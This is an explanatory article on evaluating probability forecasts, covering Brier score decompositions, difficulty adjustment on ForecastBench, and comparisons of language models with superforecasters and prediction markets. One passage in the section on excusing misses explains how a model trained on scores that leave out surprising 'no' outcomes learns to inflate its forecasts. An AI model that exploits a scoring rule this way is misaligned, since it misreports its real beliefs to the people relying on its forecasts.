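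Another approach doesn't need fixed bins. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the terms are differences between the scores of three forecasts: the one issued, a recalibrated version, and the base rate. In the shock example, the recalibrated version replaces 80% with the observed 50%, keeps 20% unchanged, and scores 0.205. The issued forecasts scored 0.25, so reliability is 0.25 − 0.205 = 0.045. The base rate scores 0.2275, so resolution is 0.2275 − 0.205 = 0.0225. The same method works for the log score or any other proper scoring rule.

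The evaluator still has to choose how to recalibrate. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) uses isotonic regression, which assumes only that the chance of a yes never falls as the forecast rises. Suppose a forecaster reports 10%, 30%, 40%, 70% and 90%, and the outcomes are no, yes, no, yes and yes. The method starts by treating each question separately, so the frequencies are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The frequency drops from 1 at the 30% forecast to 0 at the 40% forecast, so the method merges those two questions and gives both a frequency of 0.5. The frequencies are now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the procedure stops because they no longer fall at any point.

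The issued forecasts score 0.152, the recalibrated ones score 0.1, and the base rate of 60% scores 0.24. Reliability is therefore 0.152 − 0.1 = 0.052, and resolution is 0.24 − 0.1 = 0.14. The terms add up exactly, since 0.24 − 0.14 + 0.052 = 0.152. Isotonic regression prevents an evaluator from changing the result by moving the edges of the bins. But five questions are still too few to be informative, and with so few the method overstates resolution, because it recalibrates the forecasts using the same outcomes that it scores them on.

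An evaluator can also recalibrate forecasts with a straight line. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) does this and adds statistical inference for the separate terms, so an evaluator can check whether a difference in calibration is larger than chance would produce.

### Yates's version

In 1982 the psychologist Frank Yates published a decomposition that needs no groups at all. It uses the fact that the average squared difference between two quantities is the variance of the difference plus the square of the average difference. With F for the forecasts and X for the outcomes,

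Brier score = Var(X) + Var(F) − 2 Cov(F, X) + (mean F − mean X)².

Var(X) is Murphy's uncertainty. The covariance is high when the forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen. The last term measures whether the forecasts were too high or too low on average.

Without a shock, the example gives 0.25 + 0.09 − 0.18 + 0 = 0.16. After the harmful shock, it gives 0.2275 + 0.09 − 0.09 + 0.0225 = 0.25. Var(F) stays at 0.09 because the forecasts didn't change. The shock halves the covariance and makes the forecaster look biased towards yes by 15 percentage points on average, so this version is no better at isolating luck.

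Var(F) adds to the score, which seems to imply that forecasts should vary as little as possible. Yates himself warned against this reading, because a forecaster who never varies has no covariance either. Hebling Vieira rearranges the terms to avoid the confusion. With s for standard deviation, the score becomes

(s_F − s_X)² + 2(s_F s_X − Cov(F, X)) + (mean F − mean X)².

None of these terms can be negative, and all are zero for a perfect forecast. But the first can also mislead, since it seems to imply that forecasters should vary their probabilities as much as the outcomes vary, which is right only if they can foresee every outcome. If the forecaster in the example reported 100% and 0% instead of 80% and 20%, the first term would fall from 0.04 to zero, but the Brier score would worsen from 0.16 to 0.20.

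### Tournaments with mixed questions

Murphy split the Brier score into parts with weather forecasts in mind. Those questions are all about the same kind of event, such as rain, so their base rate is meaningful. When questions range across elections, wars and share prices, the base rate for "yes" depends largely on how somebody worded them.

In the example without the shock, we can reword the ten questions in the 20% group so that yes becomes no. "Will the minister resign?" becomes "Will the minister stay?", and the forecast changes from 20% to 80%. All twenty forecasts are now 80%, and sixteen of the questions resolve yes. The Brier score is still 0.16, but uncertainty has fallen from 0.25 to 0.16, and resolution from 0.09 to zero. An evaluator who looked only at resolution would wrongly conclude that the forecaster could not tell likely events from unlikely ones.

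Merkle and Hartman dealt with this problem in a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Their method regroups the possible answers across questions many times and averages the resulting terms, so the result does not depend on which answer is listed first. The tournament's questions also had between two and five possible answers, so the method adds dummy answers to questions with fewer options. These dummy answers have a forecast of zero and never occur.

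Forecasters could update their probabilities every day, and some questions stayed open for months while others closed within a week. The tournament averaged the daily scores within each question before averaging across questions. Without this step, a shock to one long question could count many times. Merkle and Hartman extended both Murphy's and Yates's formulas to scores weighted this way.

### Bias, information and noise

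Murphy's and Yates's terms describe the pattern of errors but not their causes. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) proposes a model that estimates three causes. In its example, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads.

A forecaster who has seen neither of two coin tosses should give two heads a 25% chance. One who has seen the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and this variation comes from information. A forecaster who sees the first toss but wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time would say 60% or 0%. Those forecasts are too high on average, which is bias. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a forecaster sees the first toss and an unrelated one, mistakes them for the two that count, and reports 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. This forecaster is wrong a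 quarter of the time, for a Brier score of 0.25. Using the first toss properly would score 0.125. Saying 25% every time would score 0.1875, so the noise raises the score by more than the information lowers it.

For real events, the model imagines adding up every past and future signal that bears on the question. The event happens if the total, Z*, is above zero. The forecaster acts on an imperfect version, Z. Satopää and colleagues assume that both follow normal distributions, with the variance of Z* set to 1, and define

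bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*,

information = Cov(Z, Z*),

noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*).

The model also assumes that forecasters do not know about their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them. It then estimates the three quantities for two groups of forecasters at once and calculates how much each quantity contributes to the difference between the groups' Brier scores. These contributions depend on the order in which one changes the quantities, so the method averages them over all six orders.

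Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the IARPA tournament of 2011–2015, using forecasts made 30 days before each question settled and 87 to 191 questions per comparison. Teams of superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.08, against 0.14 for ordinary teams with training in probability. The superforecasters' lower noise improved on the ordinary teams' score by 16.9%, their lower bias by 10.0% and their better information by 6.4%. Across the comparisons, removing all noise would have cut the weaker group's score by about half. Removing all bias would have cut it by about a quarter, as would supplying all missing information. Training that the organisers designed to reduce bias worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

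This suggests that superforecasters do well more because they are consistent than because they notice clues that others miss. However, "noise" is a broad category in the model. It includes overconfidence, which many people would call a bias, and other systematic errors that the model leaves out might be counted as noise too. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that taking a simple average of forecasts helps almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and add information.

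The model counts an unforeseeable shock as missing information, because its total information includes signals that do not exist yet. An information value of 1 would mean omniscience, and superforecaster teams reached about 0.60 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.66). The model cannot show how much of the remaining 0.40 a better forecaster could have found out. It also treats questions as independent, so a shock that decided many of them could distort all three estimates.

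### What the terms have shown about language models

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses the bias-information-noise model to study how training improves an AI forecaster. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI language model, on 7,076 questions from news events, rewarding its forecasts with one of five strictly proper scoring rules. They then tested each version on 965 other questions, with five forecasts per question, or 4,825 in all.

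The last three columns of the table show how much each cause contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score as estimated by the model of errors. A negative number means training increased the error from that cause. Of the two beta rules, (2,8) gives extra weight to errors at low probabilities and (8,8) gives extra weight to errors near 50%.

| Rule used in training | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
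|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1861 | | | |
| Log | 0.1653 | 6.06% | 1.29% | 2.60% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 5.75% | 3.70% | 0.44% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 6.35% | 2.16% | −0.38% |
| Beta (2,8) | 0.1677 | 6.63% | 1.90% | 0.36% |
| Beta (8,8) | 0.1731 | 3.73% | 3.68% | −1.57% |

Lower bias was the largest part of the improvement under all five rules, though only barely under the last. This differs from the human tournament, where noise mattered most. One possible reason is that only 28.5% of the test questions settled as yes, and training shifted the forecasts lower. Some of the gain may come from learning that questions from this source usually settle as no, which would help less on questions from elsewhere.

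The versions trained on the Brier and log scores finished 0.0005 apart. When Turtel and colleagues repeated both training runs with three random seeds, the order reversed, with averages of 0.1662 and 0.1651. But Brier training still gave more information in the repeated runs, and log training still gave less noise and bias. An evaluator who plans to average many forecasts might therefore prefer the Brier-trained version, because averaging removes noise.

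*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) applies Murphy's decomposition to forecasts by Claude Opus on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model saw only the question and could not search for news. About half the questions had settled by the end of 2024, so their answers might have been in its training data. The others settled on or after 30 June 2025.

| | Settled by end of 2024 | Settled from 30 June 2025 |
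|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Reliability | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

(The first column adds up to 0.208 because of rounding or binning.)

The model's Brier score was 0.014 better on the newer events than on those it might have remembered, but the score's uncertainty term fell by 0.018, which more than accounts for the improvement. The newer questions had more lopsided outcomes, so always forecasting the base rate would also have scored better on them. The model beat that forecast by 0.026 on the older questions and 0.022 on the newer ones. It was better calibrated on the newer questions but worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, as one would expect if memory had helped with the older set. Neither change is certain, because the 95% intervals for the two periods overlap on both measures.

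Both studies tested models that are now well behind the best, so their results are weak evidence of what current systems can do. But with any model, a change in the average score may come from the questions.

### Rare events carry little weight

Uncertainty also limits how much a forecaster can gain from skill. Someone who reports the correct base rate for every question scores an average of 0.25 when the base rate is 50%, but only 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 when it is 5%. Perfect foresight would therefore improve the average score by 0.25 in the first case and 0.0475 in the second.

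Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions about rare events and 50 others. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but reports 50% on all the others, for an average score of (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. A second forecaster has no insight into rare events and reports 5% for each, but improves the score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster clearly wins, with an average of (0.0475 + 0.15)/2, or about 0.10, but the first forecaster's predictions could be far more useful to someone planning for disasters.

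The log score narrows the gap but doesn't change which forecaster scores better. If the second forecaster reaches 0.15 by giving calibrated forecasts of about 82% and 18%, the average log scores are −0.347 for the first forecaster, who foresaw the rare events, and −0.338 for the second.

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. Scoring rare events separately also helps, because it keeps common ones from dominating the results, but it takes many questions. Of fifty independent questions with a 5% base rate, two or three resolve yes on average, and there is an 8% chance that none do.

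## Can scores be corrected for questions that surprised everyone?

When a shock makes an unlikely event happen, nearly every forecaster scores badly on the question, including those who judged it well. An evaluator can remove the shared part of these bad scores with a difficulty adjustment, which subtracts from each score an estimate of how badly forecasters in general did on that question.

Much of the variation in AI systems' forecasting scores comes from the questions they answer. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Murphy found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in AI systems' performance. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared seven language models and attributed 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the choice of model. If two systems answer different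 questions, their raw scores may be a poor guide to which is better.

### Subtracting a reference forecast

The simplest adjustment subtracts a reference forecast's score on the same question, such as that of a market price, from the forecaster's score. Suppose a prediction market gives an earthquake a 5% chance, while one forecaster reports 8% and another reports 2%. Negative numbers in the "relative" columns mean the forecaster beat the market.

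| Forecast | Brier if it happens | Relative to market | Brier if it doesn't | Relative to market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (market) | 0.9025 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 8% | 0.8464 | −0.0561 | 0.0064 | +0.0039 |
| 2% | 0.9604 | +0.0579 | 0.0004 | −0.0021 |

If the earthquake happens, the subtraction removes about 0.9 from everyone's score, but the forecasters who reported 2% and 8% are still 0.114 apart. That gap may be pure luck, because if the market's 5% was correct, both forecasters were off by three points and had the same excess score, 0.0009. The one who reported 2% would need 19 similar questions without an earthquake to close the gap.

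Subtracting a reference score therefore never changes the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions, but it helps when they answered different ones. Suppose two forecasters each copy the market price on twenty questions priced at 5%, with no questions in common. One of the first forecaster's events happens and none of the second's do. Their raw average scores are 0.0475 and 0.0025, which makes the second look 19 times better. Subtracting the market's score on the same questions gives both forecasters zero.

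The score stays proper because the forecaster cannot influence the amount the evaluator subtracts. Dividing by the reference needs more care. A skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's average score divided by the reference's average, so an average of 0.15 against a reference of 0.20 gives a skill of 25%. Calculating the ratio for each question and then averaging the ratios would reward forecasters for ignoring rare events. In the earthquake example, the 2% forecast has a skill of 0.84 if nothing happens and −0.06 if the earthquake strikes. Someone who believed the market's 5% could expect a skill of 0.79 by reporting 2%, but zero by honestly reporting 5%.

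The reference score can also come from a group of forecasters instead of a market. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average Brier score of all the systems that answered the question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of the median forecast from the last eleven people to forecast. Those people had roughly the same news, so a forecaster gets no credit merely for forecasting late.

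### Peer scores

Metaculus publishes two scores based on logarithms. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the baseline score as a comparison with chance. For a yes-or-no question it is 100 × (log₂ p + 1), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so 50% scores zero and a correct 100% scores 100. The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the question:

100 × (ln p − ln g),

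where g is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the others gave to what happened.

If the earthquake strikes and the only three forecasters reported 8%, 5% and 2%, their baseline scores are −264, −332 and −464, all very poor. Their peer scores are +93, +22 and −115. Peer scores always add up to zero when everyone answers the question at the same time, so a shock cannot lower the average peer score. It can still change the rankings, because the forecaster at 8% gains 93 points if the earthquake strikes but would lose only about 5 in a year without one.

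A peer score also depends on who else takes part. The same forecasts earn more points against weak forecasters than against strong ones, so comparing peer scores across tournaments is risky. The FutureEval comparisons of bots with professionals avoid this problem because both teams answer the same questions and each is scored only against the other.

### The market baseline in Prophet Arena

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) built Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses live questions from the prediction market Kalshi. They compare scores with those of an imaginary forecaster who always reports the current market price. They argue that raw Brier scores are misleading without this comparison, because the same event can be very uncertain a week ahead and nearly certain a few hours before it settles. A system that forecast later than its rivals would therefore look more skilled.

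On 1,367 events that settled before 11 October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an average Brier score of 0.184 and the market had 0.187, each with a 95% margin of error of 0.006. Several models beat the market on forecasts made long in advance, but the market overtook them as the event approached because traders reacted faster to news. Yang and colleagues therefore left out forecasts from the last three hours. Three quarters of the events came from sport, and the models are now more than a year old, so the result is more useful for understanding the method than for judging current AI.

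Prophet Arena also reports a market return, which is how much a forecaster would get back, on average, by betting one dollar on whichever side looked cheap. GPT-5 got back 94 cents, the most of the five models the researchers highlighted.

Shocks affect returns far more than they affect Brier scores. At a price of 5 cents, the forecaster who reported 8% would buy twenty "yes" tickets with a dollar and collect $20 if the earthquake struck. The forecaster who reported 2% would bet a dollar on "no" and get back $1.05 if it didn't. If the true probability is 5%, both bets return a dollar on average, but after an earthquake the first forecaster looks highly skilled and the second has lost the whole dollar.

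### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, has a harder problem. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, but the superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024 and new AI systems answer new questions every two weeks.

Each round of the benchmark has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of riots. The other half are "market questions" from Metaculus, Polymarket, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) explains how the benchmark adjusts scores for each kind.

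For dataset questions, it uses a two-way model, which treats every score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and random error:

score of forecaster i on question j = aᵢ + gⱼ + error.

The model estimates all the effects together, and the benchmark subtracts gⱼ from each score. If a shock ruins everyone's forecast on a question, gⱼ is high and nobody suffers much for it. Forecasters who never met can still be compared, provided others link them. In this made-up example, an older model answers both sets of questions:

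| | Question set A | Question set B |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | |
| Older model | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Newer model | | 0.17 |

On raw scores, the newer model trails the superforecasters by 0.07. But the older model's scores suggest that set B is 0.06 harder than set A, so the adjusted gap is 0.01.

This reasoning assumes that the older model was equally good on both sets. Suppose 0.02 of its decline came from outdated knowledge. Set B would then be only 0.04 harder, and the newer model would be 0.03 behind. To limit this error, ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate difficulty once more than a year has passed since its training data ended.

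For market questions on the main "tournament" leaderboard, the question effect is the market's own Brier score, calculated from its price on the day forecasts were due. The adjusted score is therefore the forecaster's score minus the market's, as in the earthquake example. The institute chose this rule so that forecasters could rank above the market only by outperforming it.

The benchmark then adds back the average difficulty of all the questions, so someone who always reports 50% scores 0.25, as on the ordinary Brier scale.

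### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown these scores as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

100 × (1 − √(average Brier score)).

A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100, one who always reports 50% scores 50, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 0. At the launch, superforecasters scored 70.6 and the best AI systems scored 67.9.

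Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper, then corrected themselves after two readers objected. On a single question, taking the square root turns the Brier score into the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. This incentive shrinks as the number of questions grows. In their example, where every event has a 70% chance, the best forecast to report is already very close to 70% with ten independent questions, and ForecastBench uses hundreds.

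The overall index averages the indices for market and dataset questions, so it can rank forecasters differently than their average Brier scores would. A forecaster with Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.16 has indices of 80 and 60, which average 70. A forecaster who scores 0.09 on both also averages 70, despite having a better average Brier score (0.09 against 0.10).

### Testing the adjustment

The institute tested its method on simulated forecasters, whose true skill it knew. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reports the results as rank correlations, where 1 means the score ranked everyone correctly and 0 means the ranking was unrelated to skill. The difficulty-adjusted Brier score reached 0.91, peer scores 0.81, skill scores 0.78 and raw Brier scores 0.64. Adjustment clearly helps when forecasters answer different questions, but the simulation shows how well it works only if real forecasters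 behave like the simulated ones.

Subtracting the market's score is fair only if a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus tested this assumption on 423,396 real forecasts and found that it didn't hold. The average entry did best relative to the market when the price was near 50% and worst when it was near 0% or 100%, a difference of 0.035. An entry could therefore gain or lose from its mix of questions. Among the strongest 90 entries, the difference was only 0.013, and correcting for it barely changed the superforecasters' lead over the market, from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

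Published index values can be compared only if they are from the same date, because the benchmark adds the average difficulty of the questions to everyone's score. Between April and August 2026, that average rose by 37%, and the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed.

Percentage differences are also unreliable, because they change with the average difficulty used in scoring. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the best AI's error on market questions about 50% above the superforecasters', based on scores of roughly 0.059 and 0.039. With August's average difficulty, the same forecasts would have scored about 0.080 and 0.060, a difference of 33%, though the gap would still have been 0.020.

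### The claim of parity

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5. They extended the trend in a straight line and predicted that AI models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters in July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, combined several models. A test of whether it was as accurate as superforecasters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41, and the best entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

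As with the FutureEval contests, a high p-value shows only that the data are insufficient to tell the two sides apart. The institute's own announcement included similar warnings that the human forecasts dated from 2024, that the statistical link to them grows less reliable with time, and that the overlapping intervals fit parity better than an AI lead. Alexander's "equal or beat" is a stronger claim than the institute made.

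Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected more strongly. Its *Not So Fast* complained that the benchmark compared constantly improving machines with a snapshot of people who had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. According to the company's April article, about eight superforecasters forecast each benchmark question, while even a basic commercial project uses at least sixteen.

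However, some features of the comparison favour the humans. A commenter on the forum version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) pointed out that it compared a single model with the median of a crowd, and medians usually beat individuals. This is less of a handicap for Cassi, which uses several models.

Superforecasters have cited the number of AI attempts as one reason an early AI win could be misleading, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. With hundreds of entries, the best score partly reflects luck, as in Aldous's tournaments. Such a lead can vanish quickly. On the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but only one still did by mid-April.

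The most serious objection is that the superforecasters and the AI systems have answered no questions in common. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch quotes the institute confirming this for the newer models, and calls for a contest with the same questions, starting time and information. For now, the comparison on dataset questions relies on a chain of intermediate models, and the comparison on market questions relies on the assumption that markets were equally hard to beat in 2024 and 2026. The market comparison favors the superforecasters if prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because AI systems now trade on them, and favors the AI systems if prices have become less accurate.

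The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that this would only repeat the old comparison at a later date if people again had to work alone. Still, if people and AIs answered the same questions, comparing their scores would require much less statistical adjustment, which seems a bigger gain than getting the size of the human team exactly right.

### Has anyone beaten the market?

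AI systems on the tournament leaderboard have access to the market price for market questions, and some have copied it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A system that copies the market does as well as the market when an unforeseeable event occurs, without showing any judgement of its own.

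Dominus measured how much seeing the market price improves a model's score. When the institute ran its own baseline models with and without the price, it raised their median Brier Index from 51.5 to 68.1. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters also had market prices in 2024, so their scores were no purer a test of forecasting than the models' scores.

Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better. Without the correction, two were significantly better: Cassi's system by 0.0220 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). Dominus thinks these two results can fairly be read without the correction, because other people had singled out both competitors beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were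 in the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it had done so well on many of the same questions.

The 442 scored worse than a market price ten days newer than the one in their prompts, although Dominus describes it as the price they were handed. The newer price, taken on the day forecasts were due, was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the older one on questions that had both. Some of the 442 may therefore have improved on the price they saw and still lost to the later one. For the same reason, Cassi and the superforecasters probably beat the older price by more than the figures above suggest.

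Kevin Murphy reached a similar result by scoring systems only on questions they had in common. He compared four AI systems, including his own and an earlier one from Cassi, with a program that used no language model. The program reported the market price for market questions and historical base rates for dataset questions. Only Murphy's system beat it significantly overall, mostly because of the dataset questions. On 200 market questions, his system led by 2.3 index points, which could easily have been luck.

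Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions, and says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s, and the cut came. Their Brier score was only 0.0064 better than that of a forecaster at 92%, but they would have received the worst possible score, 1.0, if a shock had stopped the cut. With eight scheduled decisions a year, it would take a long time to show that such confidence was justified.

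### Giving informative questions more weight

Difficulty adjustment subtracts something from each question's score but gives every question of the same type equal weight. Item-response models, which psychologists developed for school tests, also estimate how well each question separates strong candidates from weak ones. In the standard version, the chance that a person with ability θ answers correctly is

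1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Someone whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 1 has a 73% chance of success if a is 1, and a 95% chance if a is 3.

*An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) adapts this to probability forecasts. Its model predicts which of six possible Brier scores a forecaster will receive, instead of whether an answer is right or wrong. The model's estimate of a forecaster's expertise is in effect a weighted total of their Brier scores, with more weight on questions that better separate skilled forecasters from less skilled ones.

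They tested it on the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament in which people chose their own questions, so raw averages could reward those who chose easy ones. Estimates from the first three years predicted forecasters' fourth-year Brier scores better than raw Brier scores from those three years did.

In principle, this handles shocks better than subtraction alone. If an earthquake gives everyone a terrible score, and strong and weak forecasters do equally badly, the model estimates that the question is hard and does little to distinguish between them. It then gives the question little weight, so a forecaster with a lucky 8% no longer gains a large lead over one who reported 2%.

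The method can fail when one shock decides many questions. Suppose an earthquake settles ten of them, and the same cautious forecasters do relatively well on all ten. Scores on those questions will be correlated, so the model may overestimate how well the questions measure skill and give them more weight when they should get less.

These models also need a lot of data. Bo and colleagues first fitted their model to 241 people and 157 events, with at least 69 forecasters for every event. A benchmark with hundreds of AI entries could supply that much data, though entries that share a language model are not independent.

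### Scoring against the crowd's forecast

An evaluator can avoid the luck in outcomes by scoring forecasts against the crowd's probability. If the crowd reports c and the forecaster reports q, the penalty is (q − c)². When the crowd is exactly right, this penalty equals the excess score. In the earthquake example, the forecasts of 8% and 2% would both score 0.0009 whether or not the earthquake happened.

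But the crowd may be wrong. Suppose it reports 5% when the true probability is 20%, and one forecaster correctly predicts 20%. If forecasts are scored against the crowd, that forecaster gets a penalty of 0.0225 and someone who copied the crowd gets zero. More questions of this kind would not correct the ranking. If forecasts are scored against outcomes, the better forecaster has an expected advantage of 0.0225 per question and about an 84% chance of being ahead after 28 independent questions. The noise in outcomes averages out over many questions, but the crowd's errors may not.

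Forecasters also have a reason to misreport their beliefs under this rule. Someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance but expects the crowd to report 5% gets the best score by reporting 5%. The method therefore suits quick checks for absurd forecasts better than contests between systems that might know more than the crowd.

*Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) presents a benchmark that compares a model's confidence with a "gold" confidence based on the Metaculus crowd. The gold confidence still depends on the outcome, because its formula starts from the probability that the crowd gave to the correct answer. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance, the gold confidence is 0.72 when the event doesn't happen and 0.03 when it does. A shock that changes the outcome therefore changes the gold confidence too, even though the crowd's forecast is the same.

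Scoring forecasts against a later crowd forecast is a useful compromise. Slides from ForecastBench (2025) describe scoring unsettled market questions against the crowd's latest forecast, then switching to the outcome once it was known. If the market moves from 5% in January to 12% in June, a January forecast of 8% has a provisional squared error of 0.0016, and a forecast of 2% has one of 0.01. The forecaster who said 8% gets some credit for being ahead of the crowd, and the evaluator doesn't have to wait for the question to settle. But the later price still includes luck, since a false alarm in June could have raised it just as easily as real evidence.

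## Can an evaluator leave out the questions that a shock decided?

Difficulty adjustment keeps a question that a shock decided and tries to correct its score. Dropping the question would be simpler, but whether that is fair depends mainly on when the evaluator makes the rule. Dropping questions after seeing the outcomes rewards exaggeration. The evaluator can avoid this by writing down the condition for dropping a question in advance.

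### Excusing misses afterwards

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and knows that the evaluator is lenient. If the answer is a surprising no, there is a probability e that the evaluator will agree that nobody could have foreseen it and drop the question. A yes always counts. The forecaster's expected Brier score on the questions that count is then proportional to

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)(1 − e)q²,

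where q is the reported probability. This is lowest when

q = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − e)).

Suppose a forecaster believes the answer to a question is 80% likely to be yes. If the evaluator leaves out half of the questions that unexpectedly resolve no, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 89%. On the questions that count, that report has an average Brier score of 0.099, compared with 0.107 for the honest report of 80% (lower is better). If the evaluator leaves out all of the questions that unexpectedly resolve no, the best report is 100%.

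An AI system can learn this exaggeration even if nobody intends to cheat. If developers train a model on scores that leave out half of the questions that unexpectedly resolved "no", its 80% forecasts will move towards 89%.

In the port example, if an evaluator drops only the "no" outcomes that an earthquake caused, the best report is 96%, because 0.912/(0.912 + 0.038) = 0.96. But forecasters can also find excuses for ordinary bad years, such as a strike or a recession abroad. If the evaluator accepts these excuses half the time, the best report rises to 98%, which is too high whether or not earthquakes count.

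Forecasters also have no reason to ask the evaluator to drop a question when a shock improves their score. The forecaster who misread the trade figures and reported 10%, for example, gets a score of 0.01 when the earthquake strikes. If the evaluator drops questions only when someone complains, the scores will still include good luck but not bad.

### The forecaster's dilemma

The public often does the reverse and judges forecasts only after a disaster. An earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy killed 309 people in 2009, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis gained a reputation for superior foresight. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues cite both cases in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) and point out that a forecaster judged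 only on catastrophes does best by always predicting one.

They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of two random parts, one that a perfect forecaster could see in advance and a larger one that nobody could. A second forecaster saw neither part and always forecast the long-run distribution of outcomes. A third, the "extremist", had the same information as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast, although the outcomes had a standard deviation of only 1. The table shows the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

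| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Long-run distribution | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. This reversal happens only when outcomes are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the visible part large enough, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extreme outcomes too.

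The general problem is that the evaluator gives each score a weight that depends on what happened. If a yes has weight v and a no has weight w, the best report is

vp / (vp + w(1 − p)).

Suppose an earthquake has a 5% chance of striking, and the evaluator counts the question ten times as heavily if it does. The forecaster's best report is then 34%. The same formula covers excused misses, with a weight of 1 after a yes and 1 − e after a no.

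Sorting results by outcome is misleading even when nobody drops a question. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of supermarket sales. Every item that sold nothing on a given day looks over-forecast, because any sensible forecast of average sales is above zero. Likewise, the right port forecaster gave a 91.2% chance to every port that did not beat last year, so those forecasts all look too high. Tichy advises grouping results by forecast instead, as Murphy's decomposition does. Of the ports given a 91.2% chance, about 91.2% would have beaten last year.

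### Weighted scoring rules

An evaluator who cares most about disasters can still give extra weight to questions about them, provided the weight doesn't depend on the outcome. For example, they could ask separately whether a port's freight will fall by more than 10%, 30% and 50%, then count the Brier score on the last question five times. Because the weights are fixed, the weighted sum of these proper scores is also proper.

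The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score extends this idea to every possible threshold z:

∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

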